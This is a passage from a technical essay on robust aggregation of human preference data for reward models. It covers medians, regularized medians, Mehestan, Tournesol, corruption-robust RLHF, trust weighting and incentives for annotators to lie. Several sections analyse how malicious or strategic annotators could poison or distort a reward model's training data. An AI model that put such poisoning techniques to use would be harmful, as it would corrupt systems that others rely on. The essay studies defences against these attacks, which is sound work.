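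Randomization still applies to false answers entered in an ordinary labelling interface, but someone can bypass it by altering the stored answers or by disabling the randomizing software on their own device. Running that software on users' devices means that they don't have to trust the developers, but it gives dishonest users more power. Each bypass has a larger effect when the privacy guarantee covers all of an annotator's answers together. With 20 answers per person and a total ε of 1, the correction factor is 40, so an answer that isn't randomized has the same effect on the estimate as 40 ordinary ones.

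## Combining annotators with medians and other robust rules

The methods described so far fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons and restrict what each person can contribute to training. Developers can instead estimate each annotator's rewards separately and combine the estimates with a rule, such as a median, that extreme values cannot move far. Each annotator then supplies one set of rewards, whether they make 20 comparisons or 180.

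In the running example, each of the first nine annotators has a gap of +0.85. The tenth never chose A, so the gap that best fits their answers is minus infinity. Adding a penalty of 0.01g² to each person's loss changes the tenth annotator's gap to −7.1 and barely changes the other nine. The mean of the ten gaps is then about +0.05, and it would fall to −0.11 if the tenth annotator made 1,000 comparisons. The median is about +0.85 in both cases.

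The drawback is that each person has to supply enough data for a separate estimate. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, but the last layer of a reward model can have thousands of weights. Developers would probably have to describe responses by a few features and fit only the weights on those features for each person.

### Medians of many weights

In a linear reward model, each annotator j has a list of weights θⱼ. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. The geometric median is the list z that minimizes the total distance to everyone's weights,

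Σⱼ ‖z − θⱼ‖.

The mean minimizes the sum of the squared distances.

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can give different results. Suppose three annotators each care about only one quality of a response: accuracy, brevity or warmth. Their weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three weights for each quality are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). A response with all three qualities then scores 0, although every annotator would give it 1. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) by symmetry, so the same response scores 1.

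The geometric median always respects unanimous preferences. Unless it coincides with someone's own weights, the annotators' pulls on it cancel out:

Σⱼ (θⱼ − z) / ‖θⱼ − z‖ = 0.

Rearranging this shows that z is a weighted average of the annotators' weights, in which annotators closer to z count for more. If every annotator's reward is higher for one response than for another, the reward computed from the averaged weights is too.

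Each fraction in the sum has length 1, so every annotator pulls with the same force, however extreme their weights. With the coordinate-wise median, an annotator can pull with a force of 1 on each of the d weights, for a combined force of √d. With the mean, the pull grows with distance, so the most extreme annotator has the most influence. A minority of annotators cannot move either median arbitrarily far from the other annotators' weights. This does not settle whether an annotator can gain by lying, which the next section covers.

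### When few people judge a response

This protection depends on an honest majority among the people who judged a given response or feature, and often very few people did. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, had a single labeller.

Allouah and colleagues showed that neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient. If nine annotators each have a gap of +0.85, a tenth needs a gap of about −17.6 to bring the mean to −1.

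If the other voters are evenly split between +1 and −1, the researchers define the median as 0, and one more voter can move it to +1 or −1, whether there are two others or a thousand. If nobody else has judged the response, that one voter's score is the median.

### The regularized median

Allouah and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty that pulls the result towards zero. Their quadratically regularized median, QrMed, is the number z that minimizes

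z²/(2L) + Σⱼ |z − θⱼ|,

where θⱼ is annotator j's score for the item. The penalty has a curvature of 1/L, and each annotator's term has a slope of at most 1. By the force-over-curvature lemma, removing an annotator therefore moves the result by at most 1 ÷ (1/L) = L. As L grows, the penalty fades and the result approaches the ordinary median.

In the running example with L = 0.05, each of the nine annotators pulls the gap z upwards with a force of 1, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of z/L. The forces balance at z = 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The tenth annotator pulls downwards, which reduces the net upward force to 8 and the gap to 0.40. The shift is exactly L, and it would be the same if the tenth annotator had made 20 comparisons or 1,000. However, the penalty shrinks the honest gap of 0.85 by almost half before the tenth annotator joins.

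The table shows the effect of other values of L. The last column covers a different case, in which equal numbers of annotators have gaps of +0.85 and −0.85 and one more annotator joins the +0.85 group.

| L | Gap from nine annotators | Gap with the tenth | Shift | Shift from one more person after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | +0.45 | +0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
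| 0.1 | +0.85 | +0.80 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | +0.85 | +0.85 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No penalty | +0.85 | +0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

When nine people agree, a large L gives the better result whether or not the tenth annotator is included. A small L is useful when opinion is closely divided or very few people have judged the item.

The shrinkage also depends on how many people have judged a style. At L = 0.05, it takes 17 unanimous annotators to reach the full gap of 0.85. If three people judged another style and liked it just as much as the nine liked A, its gap would be only +0.15, so a policy would favour A just because more people had judged it. A style that three people strongly disliked would get −0.15 and look almost harmless.

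### A mean with limited influence

A median takes no account of how strongly the minority feels. Suppose 600 of 1,000 annotators have a gap of +0.5 and the other 400 have a gap of −2. The median is +0.5 and the mean is −0.5. For developers who want the mean, Allouah and colleagues designed the Lipschitz-robustified mean, LRMean:

1. Calculate QrMed with L/4 in place of L, and use it as a centre.
2. Set a radius of L·N/4, where N is the number of annotators.
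3. Move any score outside that radius to its edge, then average.

Removing an annotator changes the average in three ways, by at most L in total. It moves the centre by at most L/4, which moves the average by at most L/4. It shrinks the radius by L/4, which also moves the average by at most L/4. It also takes one number out of an average of N numbers, all within L·N/4 of the centre, which changes the average by at most 2/N times the radius, or L/2.

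The radius grows with the number of annotators, so with enough of them it covers every score and the result is the ordinary mean. If all the scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the centre does too, and a radius of 2Δ is enough. The radius reaches that size when N ≥ 8Δ/L. In the example with 1,000 annotators, Δ is 2, so at L = 0.05, 320 or more annotators would give the exact mean.

With only a few annotators, LRMean shrinks the result even more than QrMed does. In the running example, it gives a gap of 0.225 without the tenth annotator and 0.200 with them.

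### Putting annotators on the same scale

Averages and medians make sense only if all annotators' scores are on the same scale. Some annotators give only mild scores, while others use mostly the extremes. Asking annotators to compare responses partly avoids this problem, but the Bradley-Terry model determines each annotator's rewards only up to an added constant. If one annotator judged only excellent responses and another judged only poor ones, both sets of rewards might average zero.

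Stretching each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 can erase differences between responses, even when all annotators are honest and agree. Suppose 100 responses have true values from 1 to 100, and each annotator scores the two worst responses and one other. After stretching, every response except the two worst has a score of exactly 1, so the third-worst ties with the best. Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that no reasonable method that normalizes each person's scores separately and then combines them item by item can always recover a unanimous ranking.

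Their own method, Mehestan, aligns people's scales by using the items that they have both judged:

1. Stretch each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, find pairs of items that both of them scored differently, and compare how far apart they put them. Each ratio is one voter's suggestion for how much to stretch the other's scores. Combine the suggestions for each voter with LRMean.
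3. Do the same for the constant to add to each voter's scores, using the items that both voters scored.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with QrMed.

In an example from the paper, four items have true values of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0. The other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. With enough voters, Mehestan adjusts the scores as follows.

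| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, after step 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Second half, after step 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| First half, after step 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Second half, after step 3 | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Taking medians after step 1, with the convention that favours zero, would give items 1 and 2 the same score. After step 3, the two groups agree, and the distances between neighbouring items are in the correct ratio, 1:2:1.

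Aligning people with each other lets an attacker try to shrink an opponent's scale until the opponent seems indifferent between items. Mehestan therefore runs LRMean and QrMed with L/7 instead of L. One voter can then change a final score by at most L/7 through other people's scales, 5L/7 through the constants and L/7 directly, for a total of L.

This needs a lot of data. The theorem guarantees that Mehestan recovers unanimous preferences if any two voters have at least one pair of items in common that both scored differently, and if each item has at least

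(8/L) × (largest difference in true value ÷ smallest difference)²

voters. For the four items above at L = 0.05, that is 2,560 voters per item. The proof seems to treat each step as if it ran with L rather than L/7, so the safe number may be seven times higher. In most preference datasets, two randomly chosen annotators have probably never judged the same responses at all. The researchers also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

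Mehestan did well in simulations with far fewer people. Allouah and colleagues generated 150 voters and 300 items and measured the correlation between the final scores and the true values. To imitate people who judge only part of the range, they removed the scores that half of the voters gave to the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave to the worst fifth. When each voter scored enough items, Mehestan recovered the true values well, while an ordinary median did not, with or without stretching. When voters scored very few items, stretching followed by a median did better, because the items they scored overlapped too little for Mehestan.

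Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it helped considerably when some voters were malicious. The malicious voters submitted identical random scores for every item, while honest voters scored about 8% of the items. Without a limit, Mehestan did badly in this test because the malicious voters could distort everyone else's scales.

Aligning raters' scales can also improve reward models without limiting anyone's influence. Raj's *PEBS* fits an offset and a slope for each rater on top of a fixed reward model and pulls both towards the average rater's values. This predicted participants' ratings in the PRISM dataset with 8.58% less error than using one correction for everybody.

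### A working system

The video-rating website Tournesol has used a system built from these parts since September 2023. Hoang and colleagues reported a year later that over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in only about 11 comparisons, so it matters that the limits on each user's influence work when a video has few judges.

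Users compare two videos on a scale from −10 to 10. The system, Solidago, first gives each user a voting weight of at most 1 for each video, based partly on how trusted the account is. It halves the weight of private judgements. It then fits each user's scores separately, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model for graded answers, and estimates the uncertainty of those scores.

Solidago next uses a simplified Mehestan to align the users' scales. Most users have judged too few videos for the original version, which was also too slow for Tournesol's server. The simplified version matches everyone's scale to those of the 100 most active users among those who are sufficiently trusted.

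The scores also need a meaningful zero, because the regularized rules pull every score towards zero and leave videos without judgements there. Tournesol's users mostly submit videos they like, so Hoang and colleagues assume that about 15% of judged videos are worse than a random YouTube video and shift the scale to put those below zero. Developers of a reward model would also have to choose where to put zero.

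Finally, Solidago combines the users' scores for each video with a variant of QrMed (with L = 0.1) that targets the 20th percentile instead of the median. A video that half of the users love and half hate therefore scores poorly. The variant targets the 20th percentile by giving a user who wants a lower score four times as much pull as one who wants a higher score.

With these settings, and ignoring uncertainty, the nine annotators in the running example would produce a gap of 9 × ¼ × 0.1 = 0.225, and the tenth would lower it to 0.125. Tournesol displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where these values appear as 22 and 12. One objector can therefore nearly cancel four supporters, but can never lower the gap by more than L. This limit applies only to the last step, and users can also have a small effect through the alignment of scales.

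In the researchers' simulations, a smaller L made the scores more resistant to untrustworthy users, and a larger L made them more accurate when most users were trustworthy.

Tournesol scores existing videos, but a reward model has to score new responses. Developers could train a small reward model for each annotator and apply QrMed to the models' predictions for each new response. The limit of L would hold for every response, as long as the features did not depend on the annotators' data. The difference between two responses' scores could still change by up to 2L.

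### Assuming that a fraction of the labels is bad

Many robust training methods pool comparisons from all annotators and assume that only a limited number of comparisons are corrupt, so they protect least against the annotators who contribute the most comparisons.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction term δᵢ to each comparison, so that the probability of the recorded choice is

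σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + δᵢ ).

R³M penalizes each correction δᵢ by λ|δᵢ|, which keeps most corrections at zero. When a choice makes no sense under the current rewards, a large correction can account for it, so the rewards don't have to change as much to fit it. R³M beat standard training on simulated robots with several kinds of labelling error, and a DPO version beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization.

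The best correction has a simple formula, max{ ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), 0 }. Substituting it into the gradient gives each comparison a weight of

min{ 1 − σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), λ }.

R³M therefore has the same effect as clipping each comparison's weight at λ. At λ = 0.3, the gap in the running example is −1.65, the same as with clipping single comparisons earlier and worse than with no protection. If the tenth annotator made only 20 comparisons, the gap would be +1.54, which exaggerates the majority's preference.

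Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to (s + d)/n, where s is the number of corrupt comparisons, d is the number of rewards to learn and n is the size of the dataset. An annotator who corrupts m comparisons therefore raises this bound in proportion to m/n, the fraction of the data they corrupted. In the theorem, the penalty is so high that every correction is zero, so the same bound applies to ordinary training with bounded rewards.

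Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume an attacker can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. Their method discards the fraction ε of comparisons to which the current reward model assigns the lowest probability, refits the model to the rest and repeats. It then chooses a policy cautiously, allowing for errors in the rewards. The policy's shortfall grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover every feature well, and in proportion to √ε or ε^(1/4) under weaker conditions.

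In the running example, discarding improbable comparisons fully corrects the gap if the tenth annotator makes 20 comparisons. With ε = 0.1, the method drops 20 choices of B, which leaves 126 for A and 54 for B, and the gap returns to +0.85. If the tenth annotator makes 180 comparisons, choices of A are the improbable ones, so the method drops 36 of them and the gap falls from −0.62 to −0.96. Raising ε to one half, the tenth annotator's true share, increases the error further because only choices of B remain. The method can also distort the gap when every annotator is honest. With ε = 0.1 and only the first nine annotators, it raises the gap from +0.85 to +1.25.

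In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker has swapped at most K labels. The effect of a swap on the gradient depends only on how different the two responses are. Their Trim-K method therefore removes the K comparisons with the largest differences before training, without trying to identify which labels were swapped. A variant gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

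This guarantee holds for every possible set of K swaps, so it limits how far a single annotator who made at most K comparisons could move the trained weights by reversing all their answers. It applies to log-linear policies whose weights stay within a fixed region during training.

The limit is not very reassuring, however. Let s₁ to s_K be the largest possible changes in the gradient from single swaps, in order, and let δ be the next largest. Yang and colleagues' explicit limit on the total error in the gradient is

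(Kδ + s₁ + … + s_K)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

Without any defence, K swaps can change the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is smaller. Trimming can still help if removing those comparisons causes less bias than the worst case allows. In the researchers' experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the comparisons that trimming removes. It wouldn't help in the running example, where every comparison sets style A against style B and all the differences are equal.

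Capping the number of comparisons each annotator can contribute would make all three approaches more useful against a single annotator. If the cap is 20, developers can set K to 20 or choose ε to match.

### Learning whom to trust

Developers can also estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight their answers accordingly. In TriTrust, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, developed for simulated robots, annotator k prefers the first of two behaviours with probability

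σ( αₖ × difference in reward ).

The training procedure learns the trust value αₖ along with the rewards. It is positive for a reliable annotator, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one whose answers are consistently backwards. The model can still learn from that last annotator by reversing their answers.

Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues start with rewards of zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the majority determines which version the method learns. It learned the correct rewards in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, and the reversed rewards every time with one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones. In tests with ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered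 adversarial ones, and did little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

TriTrust therefore puts no useful limit on one annotator's influence. If the two groups are almost the same size, one person joining or leaving can reverse the reward model. Every annotator in these tests also labelled the same number of pairs. In the running example, by contrast, the tenth annotator's 180 comparisons would push the rewards towards B at the start, and training would then lower the other nine's trust values. With 20 comparisons, the tenth annotator would get a negative trust value and their votes for B would count as votes for A, so an honest person who preferred B would be better off not taking part.

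Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, use weights that cannot be negative. Community Notes is the system on the social network X in which users add context to misleading posts and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X's algorithm allows for each rater's general generosity and political leaning, then gives everyone equal weight in estimating a note's quality. The researchers replaced this with

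rating = rater's generosity + ρ × note quality + political match + noise,

where each rater has their own ρ. It starts at 1 and rises if the rater's scores follow the estimated quality of the notes closely, once the model has allowed for politics.

They considered trusting the raters whose scores were most predictable, but found that this favoured committed partisans. The tenth annotator in the running example, who always chooses B, is the most predictable of the ten.

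Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. They replaced the ratings of 1,000 active raters with partisan, random or uniformly positive ones. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher ρ than a randomly chosen corrupted one 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96). Corrupted raters still kept nearly half of the normal influence, with an average weight of 0.475 compared with 1.001 for honest raters. With 100,000 corrupted raters, the method separated the groups just as well, but the corrupted raters' average weight rose to 0.615.

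Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. Goyal and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 80 raters with established records who all gave the lowest rating to good notes from the other political side. The mean squared change in those notes' quality scores was 8% to 39% smaller than under X's algorithm, with the least improvement for the smallest groups. They claim that the method protects against naive attacks, but not that raters can never gain by lying. Someone could also rate honestly for a while to earn a high weight and then abuse it. The top 1% of raters had weights of at least 1.45, so the method gives some people more influence than they had before.

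A developer who wanted both learned trust and a firm limit could use the trust values, capped at 1, as voting weights in QrMed. Each person's direct effect on a score would then be at most L. But their answers would also affect how much the system trusted everyone else, and QrMed's limit does not cover this indirect effect.

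## Equal say and honest reporting

An annotator can distort a reward model by exaggerating sincere preferences to get a policy closer to the one they want. This can happen even if the annotator is not careless, malicious or especially prolific.

### Why ordinary training rewards exaggeration

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another available response. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response its own score.

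Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport. Suppose nine annotators compare four responses. Five rank them A, B, C, D and four rank them B, A, C, D. If all nine always choose according to their true ranking, A comes top. But B comes top if one of the four pretends that A is the worst response and answers as if their ranking were B, C, D, A.

| Response | Borda count, all honest | Borda count, one annotator lying |
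|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 78% |
| B | 81% | 81% |
| C | 33% | 37% |
| D | 0% | 4% |

B now has the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A. Capping the number of comparisons per annotator would not help, because all nine made the same number.

The lie works because the policy favours whichever response scores highest. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 150 in the optimal policy. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied a policy that instead chooses between two responses with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Pretending that C is better than A would then make the policy choose C over A more often, which the liar doesn't want. They prove that annotators who always choose the response they prefer gain nothing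 by lying to such a system if the training comparisons resemble the choices the policy later faces.

Annotators whose choices vary gain by exaggerating, like the earlier annotator who preferred B 60% of the time but always chose it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that overstating the strength of one's preferences always helps in this setting, and that a larger overstatement always helps more.

### Two annotators and one strategic lie

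Fitting a separate reward model to each annotator does not remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two annotators, two responses and two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. The first annotator cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth. The training method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's rewards and chooses the response with the highest total reward.

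| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| First annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first claims to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the method chooses a. If the first annotator reports a weight of −1 on warmth instead of 0, it chooses b. The liar's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0. This can also defeat MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off annotator, because the lie makes the liar appear worst off.

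One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine annotators each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and the tenth puts a weight of 1 on warmth. Response a has an accuracy of almost 1 and no warmth. Response b has no accuracy, a warmth of 0.01, and a value of almost 1 on rhyme, a third feature that nobody cares about. The tenth annotator claims to put a weight of 9 on rhyme. If b's rhyme is slightly higher than a's accuracy, the method chooses b. The total true reward falls from about 9 to 0.01, and the liar gains only 0.01.

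Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that a single strategic annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. They define welfare as an average, but their proof sums the rewards, so it overstates the loss by a factor equal to the number of annotators. With this corrected, the policy still loses nearly all of the available welfare.

The attack depends on the tenth annotator claiming a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. Scaling every annotator's weights to the same length would stop it, but the lie about warmth would still work, with response b winning by 0.53 to 0.50.

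### The price of perfect honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any exactly strategyproof method can do very badly. With k annotators and rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward can fall short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k. The argument turns training into an election:

1. Take one prompt with several possible responses, and give each response a feature of its own. Annotators can then rank the responses in any order, so a training method that picks one response is a voting rule.
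2. If no annotator can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying under the voting rule.
3. According to the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three candidates must be a dictatorship.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. The dictatorship achieves an average of about 1/k instead of nearly 1.
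5. A rule that can elect only two candidates does even worse when everyone wants a third.

Using a lottery does not avoid the result. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value the same compromise at 0.99. Choosing a dictator at random always produces someone's favourite, with an average reward of about 0.1, while the compromise would give 0.99. Gibbard later proved that the only strategyproof lotteries are mixtures of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates.

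For ten annotators, the worst-case loss is 90% of the achievable reward. For InstructGPT's 40 contractors it would be 97.5%, and more data would not reduce it. But the theorem covers only methods under which an annotator can never gain by lying. It does not apply to differential privacy with ε = 0.1, which allows an annotator to gain up to about 0.1 by lying.

### A median that escapes the theorem

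Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the average feature values policies can produce fill a box (a hyperrectangle), so developers can set each feature without affecting the others. In the example above, the policy could then combine an accuracy of 0.75 with a warmth of 0.5, and both annotators would get everything they wanted. Annotators could still disagree about whether warmth is good, but nobody would have to give up accuracy to get it.

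This makes each feature a separate vote. The policy raises a feature as far as possible if the median weight on it is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative. An annotator who likes warmth already counts on the positive side, so reporting a larger weight doesn't change the result. A false report could only change the result in the direction the annotator doesn't want.

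Without the assumption, a median can be manipulated too. Suppose three annotators have weights on accuracy and warmth of (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the policy must choose between a and b. The median weights are (1, 1), so it chooses a. The first annotator prefers b, valuing it at 2.25 and a at 2. If they report (3, −1) instead of their true weights, the median weights become (1, 0) and the policy chooses b. Real features often conflict like this. For example, a detailed answer can't also be brief, and full instructions for making a poison can't also be harmless.

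The method is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable. It works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that probably contains the weights the annotator reported. Its size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per person.
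3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median of each weight. Repeat for every possible combination to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The method is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate preferences from a limited number of answers. Consider an annotator who prefers B 60% of the time. If they answer 20 comparisons honestly, there is about a 13% chance that they will choose A more often than B, and their vote will then count for A. Always choosing B removes that risk. With 180 comparisons the risk is about 0.3%, so there is much less to gain by lying.

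For d features, with probability at least 1 − δ, an annotator can gain at most

c · κᵢ · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n )

by lying, where c is a constant. The factor κᵢ is large if annotator i's comparisons reveal little about some mixture of features that a policy might produce. Annotators cannot manipulate κᵢ as long as the developers choose the comparisons, but Anthropic's crowdworkers, who wrote their own prompts, could have.

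If everyone is honest, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

c · √( d log(k/δ) / k ) + c · k · κ* · √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ).

Here κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy alone. A bound of the same form holds if annotators report dishonestly, as long as the strategy they use is never worse for them than any other.

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it falls as more annotators join. The second is the loss from estimation error, and it rises with the number of annotators unless each of them makes many more comparisons. With constants and logarithms ignored and κ* set to 1, reducing the first term to 0.1 with five features takes 500 annotators. Reducing the second to 0.1 would then take 125 million comparisons from each of them. The method may do much better than its bound, but the bound gives no useful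 guarantee for a dataset like Community Alignment, where the median annotator made 67 comparisons.

The first term also has a problem. In the earlier example of 600 annotators with a mild preference and 400 with a strong opposite one, the median and mean favoured different styles, and recruiting more people in the same proportions would not change that. The proof therefore seems to need the further assumption that the population's median and mean coincide, which fails when a minority feels more strongly than the majority.

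### The geometric median's incentives

The geometric median also gives voters some incentive to lie. Each voter pulls on it with the same force but can change the direction of that pull by misreporting their weights. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example with three voters in which one can bring the result about 13% closer to their true weights by reporting different ones.

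In the worst case, an honest voter can end up arbitrarily many times farther from the result than if they had lied. This happens when the other voters' opinions fall almost along a single line, as they might if one issue divided people sharply and they roughly agreed about everything else. The best lie is then to report weights closer to that line. If everyone does this, the reports become more polarized than the voters are, which increases the incentive to lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that voters could end up ignoring every issue except the most divisive one.

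Their results are more reassuring for large groups with varied opinions. If voters' weights come independently from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, an honest voter ends up at most 1 + s times as far from the result as they would by lying. The value of s depends on the curvature of the average distance around the geometric median. It is 0 if the curvature is the same in every direction, between 0.25 and 3 if it varies fourfold, and at least 4 if it varies a hundredfold. Voters have more to gain from lying when they care most about the polarized issues. Stretching the space before taking the median can correct this, but the researchers leave open how to find the right amount.

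Taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof for voters who want the result to be close to their own weights, although groups can still gain by colluding. But it can overrule a unanimous preference, as the example with accuracy, brevity and warmth showed. The regularized median used for single scores also gives annotators good incentives, because one who thinks a score is too high already lowers it as much as they can by reporting honestly. An annotator who cares only about which response ranks first could still give its rival a lower score than they believe it deserves, but the limit on each annotator's influence caps the effect of such a lie.

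### Voting on one choice at a time

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. Wojtowicz and colleagues build on this by treating the policy's work as a long series of choices between two responses. They use each annotator's reported weights to work out that person's vote on every choice, then combine the votes on each choice separately. Any combining rule works if an extra vote for a response never reduces its chances and a unanimous vote always wins. Lying about one choice doesn't affect the others, and exaggerating has no effect because only the direction of each vote counts.

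In the running example, a majority vote would always produce style A. Another permitted rule picks an annotator at random for each request and follows that person's preference, which would produce style A 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model with suitably random responses can reproduce the average effect of this random choice on every annotator, exactly in most cases and as closely as desired in the rest, so developers don't need ten separate models.

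Drawing a new annotator for each request also limits each annotator's influence much more tightly than choosing one dictator for the whole policy. Each of N annotators can change the probability of any response by at most 1/N. A malicious annotator would still decide some responses, about 280 in a million requests with Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators.

These guarantees apply to a simplified system. A chatbot chooses among countless possible answers instead of two, and its developers have to estimate people's preferences from noisy comparisons. The theorems also assume that each annotator's preferences are linear in known features.

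The lottery can also perform very poorly when a small group cares strongly about something and the majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its average reward can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. They did not find this pattern in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems or chatbot responses, where the lottery's losses were limited.

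Testing cannot replace a proof that no one gains by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes auction rules that neural networks learned. The rules appeared strategyproof during training, but researchers found profitable lies when they searched harder.

Developers could also pay annotators for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction methods, which can reward truthful opinions even when no correct answer exists to check them against. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical, and ordinary users who judge responses in passing usually receive none.

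### Is an equal limit fair?

Whether an equal limit is fair depends on why developers ask for people's judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave.

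InstructGPT's contractors followed detailed instructions, so they mostly applied the designers' judgement. Annotators in that role have no right to an equal say, although capping each one's influence may still protect against mistakes and poisoning. When annotators provide evidence about facts, their weights should differ, since a pharmacist knows more than most people about drug doses. The case for equality is strongest when annotators act as representatives. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over a system's behaviour, but that a random or representative group might, if the developers agree to be bound by it. If only the group has authority, no member is entitled to a larger share of it for working longer hours or exaggerating.

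An equal limit on each annotator's influence also protects people from extremists. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that responded fully to strength of feeling would give the most influence to those people and to anyone willing to pretend to feel as strongly.

### When a minority has more at stake

When everyone has equal influence, the majority can outvote the people who need the system most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families. For a minority of users, that information may determine whether they can afford college.

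Suppose 80 high-income students each lose 1 unit of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 low-income students each gain 100. Mentioning it produces a net benefit of 1,920 units. But if each student makes one comparison, 80% vote against mentioning it, and the reward gap is ln(20/80) = −1.39. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the information out, even though every student has exactly the same say.

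A cap can make this worse. Low-income students might care enough to submit five comparisons each, which would produce 100 votes for mentioning the grant and 80 against, a gap of +0.22. A cap of one comparison per person would return the gap to −1.39. But the number of comparisons is a poor measure of need, since a troll could also submit five.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which response has the highest average value to people, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Making better use of the same comparisons therefore would not solve the problem in general. Developers could ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, but annotators would then have a reason to exaggerate, and taking their answers at face value would be unfair to anyone who answered honestly. Ignoring strength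 of preference, however, is unfair to the low-income students.

Another objection is that equality among annotators may do little for people who aren't annotators. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) points out that preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western, educated people, and that a few thousand annotators may shape a system with billions of users. Giving each annotator the same influence preserves any recruitment bias. It also gives answers that may not express a settled opinion the same weight as firmly held views. In one test in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

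### Limits for groups and limits on harm

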